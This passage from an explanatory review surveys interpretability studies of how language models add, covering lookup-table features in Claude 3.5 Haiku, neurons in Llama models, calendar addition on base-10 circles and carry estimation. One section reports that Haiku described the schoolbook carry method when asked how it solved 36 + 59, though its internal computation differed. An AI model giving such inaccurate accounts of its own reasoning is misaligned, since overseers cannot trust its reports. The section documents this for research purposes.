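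When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku changed the year from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence for the lookup table than the reversed features in 36 + 59, because the new last digit is the last digit of 9 + 9. The result also shows that the feature isn't limited to prompts with a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues do not explain how Haiku detects that such a text calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

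Sometimes a sum is only a step towards the answer, as in the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 raise the logit of 9, but they also activate features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour using 9 in the multiplication over giving it as the answer. Haiku can therefore use the same lookup table for a simple sum and for a step in a longer calculation.

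### The model's explanation of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They made an attribution graph for the answer 95 here too and found the same groups of features as in the shorter prompt, so the different wording had not changed Haiku's method.

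The explanation is partly right, since Haiku does look up the last digit of 6 + 9. But the graph has no step that carries a 1 into the tens column. Instead, the graph shows Haiku estimating the whole sum, a large part of the computation that the explanation leaves out. Haiku might still compute a carry that is hidden in the graph's error terms.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which presumably describe the method taught in school. It learned to produce answers directly through weight adjustments that made correct answers more likely, whether or not the resulting method resembled the school one. They demonstrate the mismatch with only one sum, but that is enough to show that a model can describe a plausible method that gives the right answer but differs from its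 internal computation.

### The same search in Llama's neurons

Researchers can also find features of this kind without a replacement model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's own neurons, which avoids error terms from an imperfect reconstruction. On a test of subject-verb agreement, their circuits were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoders, another method of learning interpretable features.

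They then repeated the addition study with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 10,000 sums. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the highest logits on every sum, and scored how well these contributions separated sums with a certain property from the rest. The score is the probability that a random sum with the property gets a larger contribution than a random sum without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, while 1 and 0 both mean perfect separation.

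For each of the ten last digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999. As a control, Arora and colleagues searched for neurons that track remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one strong neuron for odd and even sums and one for divisibility by 5. For 3, 7 and 9, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the search doesn't find a neuron for every property. The divisors with strong neurons, 2, 5 and 10, are also the short periods that other researchers found in number representations.

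Arora and colleagues also found many neurons for the tens digit of the sum, but with less regular patterns. They suggest that these neurons may estimate the whole sum instead. One neuron in layer 20 gives some support to this, because it scored 0.93 both for sums with a tens digit of 3 and for sums with a tens digit of 4, as expected if it responded to a range of sums.

No single neuron determines the last digit. Even the strongest neuron contributed less than 4% on average on the sums it responded to, which is consistent with many neurons each contributing a little. Some of the neurons also seem to respond to dates in ordinary text. An automatic labelling program had described a neuron for sums ending in 7 as responding to years ending in 7, and one for sums with a tens digit of 6 as responding to texts about Lyndon B. Johnson, who was US president in the 1960s.

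These results confirm that neurons in another model track the last digit and something like the size of the sum. They don't confirm the lookup table, because Arora and colleagues searched only for properties of the sum. A neuron active only when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 would respond to a fifth of the sums ending in 5 and score about 0.6, below their cutoff of 0.8. Such neurons may also be less necessary in Llama, because its gated MLPs can multiply, so the argument that a single step can't detect a general sum doesn't directly apply. For addition, the researchers also only estimated the neurons' influence and didn't test it by changing the neurons.

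Researchers outside Anthropic can't check the lookup table in Haiku itself because the model's weights are not public, but they can use Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracing library to look for similar features in open models. Haiku was a lightweight model even when it came out in October 2024, and neither Anthropic paper tests whether larger or later Claude models add in the same way.

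## How Llama 3.1 8B adds months, weekdays and hours

Some everyday questions are modular addition problems. Six months after August is February because August is month 8, 8 + 6 is 14, and 14 is 2 modulo 12. Weekdays work the same way with modulus 7, and hours with modulus 24. Researchers can use these questions to give a pretrained model nearly the same task the small networks were trained on and check whether it uses the same method.

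### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B for groups of features that together form a shape with more than one dimension. In both models, the days of the week lie on one circle and the months on another, each in calendar order. In Mistral, the word "winter" also lies on the circle of months, between December and January.

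They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama got 143 of the 144 month questions right and Mistral got 125. Both did worse on weekdays, where Llama got 29 of 49 right and Mistral got 31.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the models use the circles by moving the starting day or month to another position on its circle and replacing the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the logits towards the new answer almost as much as patching the entire layer did. They also found a circle for the answer in layer 25 of Mistral, but only after subtracting everything that the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately.

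Since the model has one circle for the starting month and another for the answer, a natural prediction is that it rotates from one to the other. To add six months to August, it would start at 8/12 of a turn and add 6/12. The total is 14/12, or one full turn plus 2/12, which is the position of February. Engels and colleagues suggested that the models may use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, but did not test how the models get from one circle to the other.

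### Errors at the end of the cycle

Feucht and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested the prediction in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with the number of months, days or hours ranging up to two full cycles. The table gives the model's accuracy, with the same questions split in two ways.

| Task | Adding up to one cycle | Adding more than one cycle | Sum stays within the cycle | Sum passes its end |
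|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 51% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 61% |

Llama 3.1 8B makes most of its mistakes when the count goes past December, Sunday or 23:00, as in "four months after November". If the model added by rotating around a circle, this question should be as easy as "four months after January", because a circle has no beginning or end.

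This evidence is useful but not conclusive. Engels and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B 144 month questions, 78 of which went past December, and it made only one mistake. They used a slightly older model and different wording, and they counted only month names as possible answers. Any of these differences could affect the error rate.

Feucht and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B to do modular addition explicitly, with questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?" It did poorly for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. Some of these questions involved numbers up to 200, so the researchers repeated the test for 7, 12 and 24 with sums no larger than those in the calendar questions. The model still did worse than on the calendar questions. Engels and colleagues had seen the same contrast in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. These models' success on calendar questions therefore doesn't come from a general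 ability to find remainders.

### Searching for the month inside the model

To find out where the model combines its inputs, Feucht and colleagues needed to change one input without changing the other. Ordinary activation patching often can't do this, because the vector at the last token may hold both the starting month and the number of months to add, and replacing the vector changes both.

Distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for a few directions in the vector that carry only one piece of the information it holds. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. In effect, it rotates the coordinate axes until a few of them line up with that information, then patches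 only those coordinates.

Suppose that researchers want to find the starting month. They take the question "two months after April" and patch in something from "six months after October". If the patch transfers only the starting month, the model should answer December, which is two months after October. If it transfers the entire answer, the model will say April, and if it transfers nothing useful, the model will say June. A training procedure adjusts the directions until the patches give December, and does the same for thousands of other pairs, while the weights of the model stay fixed. The patch itself is

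$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o),$$

where $h_o$ is the activation from the original question, $h_c$ is the activation from the other question, and the columns of $R$ are the directions. The part in brackets is the difference between the two activations along those directions. Everything else in $h_o$ stays the same.

Feucht and colleagues trained the directions on 3,584 pairs of questions and tested them on 512 others. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, but eight directions were enough for months and weekdays, and hours and ordinary sums took up to 16. The table shows how often a patch at the last token in layer 18 produced the expected answer. They patched the two inputs just before the layer's MLP and the result just after it.

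| Task | Starting point | Amount to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Ordinary sums | 62% | 64% | 97% |

Patching the starting month succeeds about 80 percentage points less often after the MLP has run than before. Feucht and colleagues conclude that this MLP combines the two inputs. They could not separate the two numbers as cleanly in ordinary sums, perhaps because earlier layers have already mixed them.

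These scores are not enough to tell what kind of addition the model performs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that methods of this type assume an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. The search would succeed whether the model rotates around a circle of months or adds 8 to 6, because both involve a starting month, a number of months and a result.

Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for the circles, using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. At the position of the word "August", they found the circle of months throughout the model. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer is already present in layer 18. This is evidence against rotation, but it is not conclusive, because the probes searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most. A fainter circle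 could lie outside those directions. In Mistral, the answer's circle did so until Engels and colleagues removed the influence of the inputs.

### A sum of 14 in a question about months

A better test is to swap activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. If Llama 3.1 8B answers the August question by computing 8 + 6 = 14, the output of layer 18 should contain much the same information as it does for the prompt "6 + 8 =".

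When Feucht and colleagues patched this information from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, they expected the model to answer February, the fourteenth month counting past December. For months, such patches produced the expected answer about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without a patch. For weekdays and hours, they produced it at least 40% of the time.

Patching in the other direction provides the strongest evidence in the study. "Two months after January" and "three months after December" both have the answer March, but their sums are 3 and 15. A model that rotated around a circle of months would represent both results as the same point, so it couldn't distinguish them. When Feucht and colleagues patched these questions into ordinary sums, the model answered 3 for the first and 15 for the second. Across all the month questions, more than 60% of the patches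 produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none made the model answer with a month.

This experiment also shows where many of the mistakes come from. Twenty months after October is June, and the sum is 10 + 20 = 30. Llama 3.1 8B gets this question wrong, but patching its activation into an ordinary sum produces 30. Patching produced the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model answered incorrectly. So on these questions the model usually adds correctly but fails to convert the sum into the right month. This would explain why questions that go past December are so much harder.

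Feucht and colleagues plausibly suggest that the extra 100 appears because the model never has to represent hundreds when it works with months, where the largest sum in their questions is 36. A patch from a month question therefore doesn't reliably determine whether the answer is 14 or 114. The circles they found later don't distinguish the two numbers either, because all the periods divide 100 and both numbers have the same position on every circle.

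The results for weekdays are less consistent. Patching a weekday question into a sum produced numbers that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. In another experiment, the results made most sense with Saturday as day 0, which would make Monday day 2. Feucht and colleagues suspect that this happens because weekdays have no standard numbering, but they say they don't understand how the model numbers them. Hours are less informative because "18:00" already contains a number. Months are the clearest case of a model turning a word into a number, adding to it, and turning the result back into a word.

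### Circles borrowed from ordinary sums

Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B represents written numbers on base-10 circles. Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B also uses such circles when a question contains only words. They trained probes on ordinary sums, trying every period up to 150, and could read periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 clearly from the activations. The signal was more diffuse for longer periods, of which they kept 50 and 100, partly because these fit a base-10 system. When they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the sums again appeared on circles with these periods rather than periods of 12, 7 or 24.

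The researchers then used the probes to change the model's answers. In "four months after March", the sum is 7, for July. To steer the model towards June, they moved the activation on each circle to the position of 6. On average, this raised the probability of the intended answers in all the tasks, although the probes had been trained only on sums.

However, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Even then, steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but mostly failed with "three months after January". Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in the research, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in its post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model doesn't normally produce activations this large, so steering shows that these directions can control the answer, but not how much they affect it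 at their usual strength. Removing parts of the model avoids this problem.

### Twenty-eight neurons

For each neuron in the MLP of layer 18, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of its output vector lay within the directions that carry the result of an ordinary sum. Most neurons scored low. The researchers set a threshold by eye, and 28 neurons passed it, about 0.2% of the total.

When they repeated the search for the other tasks, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one hours neuron were among the 28. Goodfire suggests that training encourages this sharing because a model has a limited number of parameters. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it for these neurons.

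The next table shows what happened when Feucht and colleagues set neurons in layer 18 to zero. For the calendar tasks, it covers additions of up to one cycle. The baseline accuracies differ slightly from those in the first test.

| Task | Unaltered model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
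| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

For ordinary sums, removing the 28 neurons lowers accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the same MLP leaves it at 86%. The other layers were intact in both cases, so the 28 neurons do not perform the whole addition by themselves. Some correct answers also don't depend on them, since accuracy without them is still well above chance. When the other neurons in the MLP were removed, most of the errors came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

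Removing the 28 neurons also lowered accuracy for all six alternative wordings tested. Reversing the sign of the neurons' activations lowered accuracy more than removing them did, to 3% on ordinary sums. This makes sense if the neurons write positions on circles, because a reversed neuron pushes the result towards the opposite side of the circle.

The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, a neuron in the period-5 group is active at every fifth sum and writes to the circle of period 5. The groups write in perpendicular directions, so each can set its own circle without changing the others.

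Each of the 28 neurons multiplies two readings. In questions about hours, 17 of them take one reading mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. In neuron 8887, one reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron therefore responds to 15:00 plus six hours, where the sum of 21 also leaves a remainder of 1. The lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to similar combinations.

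The trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm also require a product of a wave in one number and a wave in the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step in their study of the helix in GPT-J, so the findings about the 28 neurons fill part of that gap. But the individual neurons vary, and in ordinary sums both readings of every neuron depend on both numbers. Feucht and colleagues show that the combined output of a group points to the right place on its circle. They do not show that the products occur in the proportions the identities require, which Nanda and colleagues did show for their small network.

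### Adding 18 and 4 on several circles

Take the question "four hours after 18:00", where the sum is 22. Each circle has its own small addition, with positions given as fractions of a turn:

| Period | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Position of the sum | Sums with this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20, 22, 24 and all other even numbers |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4, the same as 0.4 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27 … |
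| 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2, the same as 0.2 | 2, 12, 22, 32 … |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1, the same as 0.1 | 2, 22, 42, 62 … |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 22, 72, 122 … |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 22, 122 … |

For this question, Feucht and colleagues plotted the contributions of individual neurons as arrows on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. On each circle, the arrows from the matching group of neurons differ in length and direction, but their sum points to the position of 22, even if no single arrow does.

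When Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the time, it adds modulo 2, 5, 10 and so on in parallel, as it does for ordinary sums. It does not add modulo 24.

The circle of period 100 gives every number from 1 to 100 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. The shorter circles separate neighbours more widely, as the fast waves do in GPT-2-XL. For example, 22 and 23 are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

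Llama 3.1 8B barely uses period 100 to answer the calendar questions. The directions that carry their results overlap mostly with the shorter periods. Only the directions for ordinary sums, which go up to 200, overlap strongly with period 100.

Feucht and colleagues tested the role of the circle of period 2 by removing only two of the 28 neurons, one that responds when an even number is added to an odd one and another that responds when both numbers are even. In month questions, this moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring months, whose numbers have the opposite parity. If the sum is 14 (February), for instance, the neighbours are 13 (January) and 15 (March). The circle of period 2 therefore helps the trained model distinguish the right month from its neighbours. It is less clear why training produces this particular set of circles, and Goodfire calls this "something of an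 open question". In exact arithmetic, some of them are redundant, because by the Chinese Remainder Theorem the circles of period 2 and 5 already determine the last digit.

### From the sum back to the calendar

After layer 18, the model still has to turn 14 into February. In the small networks, going round the circle removes multiples of the modulus. None of the circles in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B has period 12, so the model needs an additional step. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how this step works.

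Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered all month questions with sums up to 12, 68% of those with sums from 13 to 24, and 31% of those with sums from 25 to 36. A general procedure for subtracting 12 might do better on larger sums. The pattern would fit a learned table that maps 13 to January and 14 to February, with less reliable entries for numbers that people rarely use for months. This is only a guess, and other mechanisms could fail in the same way.

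The circle that appears in layers 22 to 25 probably represents the answer after this conversion. Some evidence from a larger model suggests that such late circles affect the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving activations along a circle of weekdays in layer 70 of Llama 3.1 70B made the model's answers go through the days in order, though its predictions became less certain when the question involved adding more days. A circle can therefore help produce the answer even if the model does the addition elsewhere.

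The circles in the early layers may also be compatible with base-10 addition. When Engels and colleagues moved the starting month to a new position, the later layers presumably treated it as a different month and converted it into a different number. That would change the answer as they observed, whether or not the model rotated anything.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with the image of a dial. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's representation towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that the time of day shifts a weekday's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When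 they moved a layer 2 activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's behaviour changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. The model could still add whole days by rotation, which requires only seven positions, but these results make the early circle look more like a set of labels in calendar order.

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and only questions that count forwards. They did not test questions such as which month is four months before July, or how many months lie between July and September. They also did not repeat their experiments on Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues found a clear circle for the answer, so Mistral 7B could add weekdays differently.

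## Longer numbers, other operations and other wordings

Most of the experiments on pretrained models used two operands of at most three digits, written as numerals. An algorithm such as column addition should work just as well on longer numbers and in other wordings, whereas a collection of narrow rules should fail on particular kinds of problem. Tests outside the usual range can therefore help distinguish them, although a model that carries out a general procedure imprecisely would also fail on some problems more than others.

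### Guessing a carry from the next column

A model that writes a sum from left to right has to anticipate any carry into the digit it is writing. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that pretrained models estimate this carry from only the next column to the right. They studied Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which split numbers into single digits, and Llama 3 8B, which doesn't.

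If the digits in the next column add up to $t$, the proposed rule considers two possible carries:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and $c_{\max}$ is the largest carry that could arrive from further right. With two operands, $c_{\max}$ is 1. If the two results agree, the model uses that carry. If they differ, it picks one at random.

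In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, which produces a carry of 1 whatever the units digits are. The first digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the sum, 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, and the carry from the units digits (7 + 5 = 12) raises that to 10, so the sum is 402. But the rule doesn't use the units digits, so it starts the answer with 3 half the time.

With two operands, 9 is the only ambiguous value among the 19 possible column sums. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predict that the models get (18 + 0.5)/19, or 97.4%, of first digits right. On 5,000 sums of three-digit numbers, Gemma got 97.1% right without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one. Mistral got 94.6% and 97.5%.

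The match is partly a coincidence, because the prediction treats all 19 column sums as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so about 10% of random sums are ambiguous, and guessing on those should lower accuracy to about 95%. The models usually do better than that, and the table shows why by giving their accuracy on the first digit in a test with 100 sums of each kind.

| Kind of sum | Example | Rule | Mistral | Gemma |
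|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens add up to less than 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tens add up to less than 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to more than 9 | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |

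Nearly all the errors occur on the sums that the rule can't resolve, which is good evidence that both models have trouble with a carry from two columns away. But they still get 71% to 86% of these sums right, so they must have some information about the units, though it seems to be limited. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations from which the models write the first digit. The probes for the last digit of the sum stayed below 24% accuracy in every layer, while the probes for the tens digit did notably better.

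Adding more numbers allows larger carries and makes more column sums ambiguous. With four numbers, nine of the 37 possible column sums are ambiguous. The predicted accuracy on the first digit falls from 87.8% with four numbers to 54% with eleven. Given one solved example, Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy followed this decline fairly closely, but was somewhat lower than predicted with eight or more numbers.

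Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as one token and got at least 99% of every kind of sum in the table right. It had difficulty with some sums of six-digit numbers, which take up two tokens. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and produce a carry only because they receive one from the tens. It did not drop sharply when the hundreds digits produced the carry by themselves. To predict the carry into the thousands digit, the model seems to rely mostly on the hundreds digits, which are the first of the three digits in the next token.

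A model that added column by column would not have this weakness, so these results favour a narrow rule. The study tested only three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, so it doesn't establish Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that language models are "inherently limited" in this way. Quirke and Barez found a similar weakness in a small one-layer network, and adding a second layer and more training on long carry chains removed it.

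### A running carry close to a whole number

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute errors of this kind to imprecision. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open model that writes one digit per token, 10,000 different sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no error could result from an earlier one.

Their explanation uses a quantity they call the carry potential:

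$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the true carry. For the hundreds column of 147 + 293, $\Phi$ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40. For 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random error and then rounds down. An error of 0.03 doesn't change the carry when $\Phi$ is 1.40, but it can turn 1.02 into 0.99, which rounds down to 0, so the model misses the carry.

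If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is approximately

$$P = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. In Qwen3-4B, the error rate did peak when $\Phi$ was close to a whole number and was lowest about halfway between two whole numbers. The best fit had $\sigma \approx 0.05$ and explained 80% of the variation. With four numbers $\sigma$ rose to 0.12, and with five to 0.25.

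The lookahead rule and the noisy estimate predict errors on much the same sums, since a column sum of 9 always puts $\Phi$ near 1. But the noisy estimate also explains why Mistral and Gemma do better than chance on those sums. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and random units digits, the formula predicts about 73% accuracy when the tens digits sum to 9. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%. The comparison is rough because $\sigma$ comes from a different model adding more and longer numbers.

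Wen and colleagues also report that the activations in the last layer form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write, and that the position within a cluster depends on the incoming carry. Suppose a column's own digits add to 11. The model should write 1 with no carry, 2 with a carry of 1, and 3 with a carry of 2. The activations for these three cases lie along a path through neighbouring clusters. In most errors, the activation lies between two clusters on such a path, so the written digit is off by one. The clusters for 0 and 9 are far apart, whereas these digits would be next to each other on a circle of period 10.

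These pictures come from UMAP, a method that reduces activations to two dimensions and can distort distances. But Wen and colleagues found the same ordering in the full activations. They also shifted activations along one of the paths, which changed the digit the model wrote. In the four examples they give, activations near a boundary needed a smaller shift than those well inside a cluster.

Finally, they tried to correct the model's errors. They used one probe to read the column sum and another to read $\Phi$, and replaced the model's digit if it didn't fit the two readings. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. When they supplied the true carry and took only the column sum from a probe, 96.0% of the digits were correct. With the true column sum and a probe for the carry, the figure was 90.5%, so the carry is the less reliable of the two.

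At each position, Qwen3-4B seems to combine an accurate column sum with an imprecise estimate of the carry, which is some evidence for a reusable procedure. However, Wen and colleagues mainly examined the last layer, where most of the computation is already done. They did not find the parts of the model that produce the column sum and the carry, and many narrow heuristics could produce both.

### Attention, MLPs and a third operand

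*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) examines what different parts of a model do. It compares GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022 with 44 layers, with GPT-2-XL, using prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". GPT-NeoX-20B solved 97% of additions with numbers below 100 and 79% of those with numbers up to 520. GPT-2-XL without fine-tuning solved 8% and 0%, respectively.

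The logit lens was applied after every attention layer and every MLP. In GPT-NeoX-20B, number tokens held between 87% and 99% of the probability after the attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, and these numbers were often operands. The first operand was the top candidate after at least one attention layer in 49% of the prompts, and the second in 45%. Neither appeared among the top candidates after any MLP. The right answer gained probability after the MLPs, starting around layer 35 for larger sums and earlier for smaller ones.

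This agrees with what Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-J, where attention brings the operands to the last token and late MLPs produce the result. To test the role of attention, Baeumel and colleagues swapped the outputs of attention layers between prompts. For example, replacing the attention output of layer 14 with the one from a subtraction prompt lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. They did not swap MLP outputs, so their evidence about MLPs comes only from the logit lens.

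In 64% of the prompts, one operand appeared as a top candidate and the other never did. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model works like a function, taking one operand as its input and gradually transforming the other into the result. But they acknowledge that the operand that never appeared may be present in a form the logit lens doesn't show.

They found no clear division of work in GPT-2-XL and suspect that this is why it fails. The comparison can't show whether they are right, because a model that barely attempts the task would show no clear pattern anyway. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, it added almost perfectly even though its attention layers and MLPs could partly replace each other, so accurate addition doesn't seem to require a clear division of work.

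GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12% of three-operand problems such as "75 + 16 − 48". In 62% of the problems, no more than one operand appeared as a top candidate after any attention layer. The model apparently can't use its two-operand method twice in one pass, first to add 16 to 75 and then to subtract 48 from the result. This suggests that the method is narrower than the model's good results on two operands imply.

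### Digits, words and code

Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and found large differences in accuracy. Wording should make no difference to an arithmetic procedure once a model has recognised the numbers and the operation. The table shows how many of 2,520 multiplications each model solved.

| Model | Symbols | Code | Words |
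|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 73% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 97% | 65% |

The models might use different neurons for each format, or the same neurons less effectively. To find out, Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second half of Llama 3 8B by their effect on the answer, separately for each format, and kept only those near the top of all three rankings. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and less when the researchers included weaker ones.

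For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its performance when the researchers replaced all but the shared neurons in these layers with averages. This required rankings that included the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons seriously reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format and got wrong in another. At the last token of the failed prompt, they replaced the shared neurons' activations with those from the successful prompt. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Doing the same with random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit and not from the use of a different one.

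The transfer shows that the formats share the neurons that write the answer, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the failed prompts. The copied neurons are in the layers where the answer emerges, so their activations in the successful prompt probably already represent the right answer. The fault could be in earlier layers, for instance in how attention moves the operands from a word problem.

Most of the shared neurons also seem to have similar functions in each format. When the researchers labelled them using Nikankin and colleagues' heuristic types, the labels for any two formats overlapped by 75% on average. Only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats; the share was 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication. A heuristic that covers only a narrow set of numbers can therefore still work for several wordings.

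Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied five models with about two to eight billion parameters on ten tasks, including calculation, spelling out a formula and choosing the correct verb form. For each task, they estimated which connections between components mattered most and kept the top 2.5% as its circuit. They then tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task.

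The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, even though the second answer also had to be a word. Spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" without calculating it involved a different circuit, so the task mattered more than the symbols. Circuits for grammar tasks overlapped little with those for arithmetic and did poorly on it. This is evidence that a part of the model handles arithmetic in different notations, but similar circuits don't guarantee equal accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B solved 96% of the problems in digits and 85% in number words, and Qwen3-8B solved 91% and 77%.

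These problems have three operands, so Llama 3.1 8B can combine three numbers in one pass, which GPT-NeoX-20B mostly failed to do. However, the examples use much smaller numbers, and a model could have memorised many of the results.

The same study has some evidence against a step-by-step procedure. When Kisako and colleagues asked which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B were almost always right. But the circuits for this task and for calculation could not fully replace each other. The researchers suspect that the models calculate several terms at once, possibly with a bag of heuristics, instead of working out the order of operations first. This is speculative, since a model could follow the right order without using the components it uses to state that order in an answer.

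The separation between tasks also depends on the size of the circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit made of the top 2.5% of connections for spelling out formulas could also calculate reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues think it contained connections the spelling task doesn't need. In Qwen3-8B, the separation between arithmetic and language became clearer when they used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. All the circuits come from one method of estimating importance, and the main tests cover only the first token of each answer.

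### The same number from text and images

A multimodal model can also read an arithmetic problem from an image. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, tested whether Gemma 4 12B, a 48-layer Google model, represents a result the same way whether the problem is given as text or as an image, and whether it is an addition or a subtraction. For example, 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 both give 52. All operands and results were between 0 and 99, and the researchers kept only problems that the model solved in both text and images.

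They used distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues had used to study calendar questions in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four conditions, they looked for 22 directions in layer 43 that control the answer. When they replaced the activation along these directions with the activation from another problem, the model gave the other problem's answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

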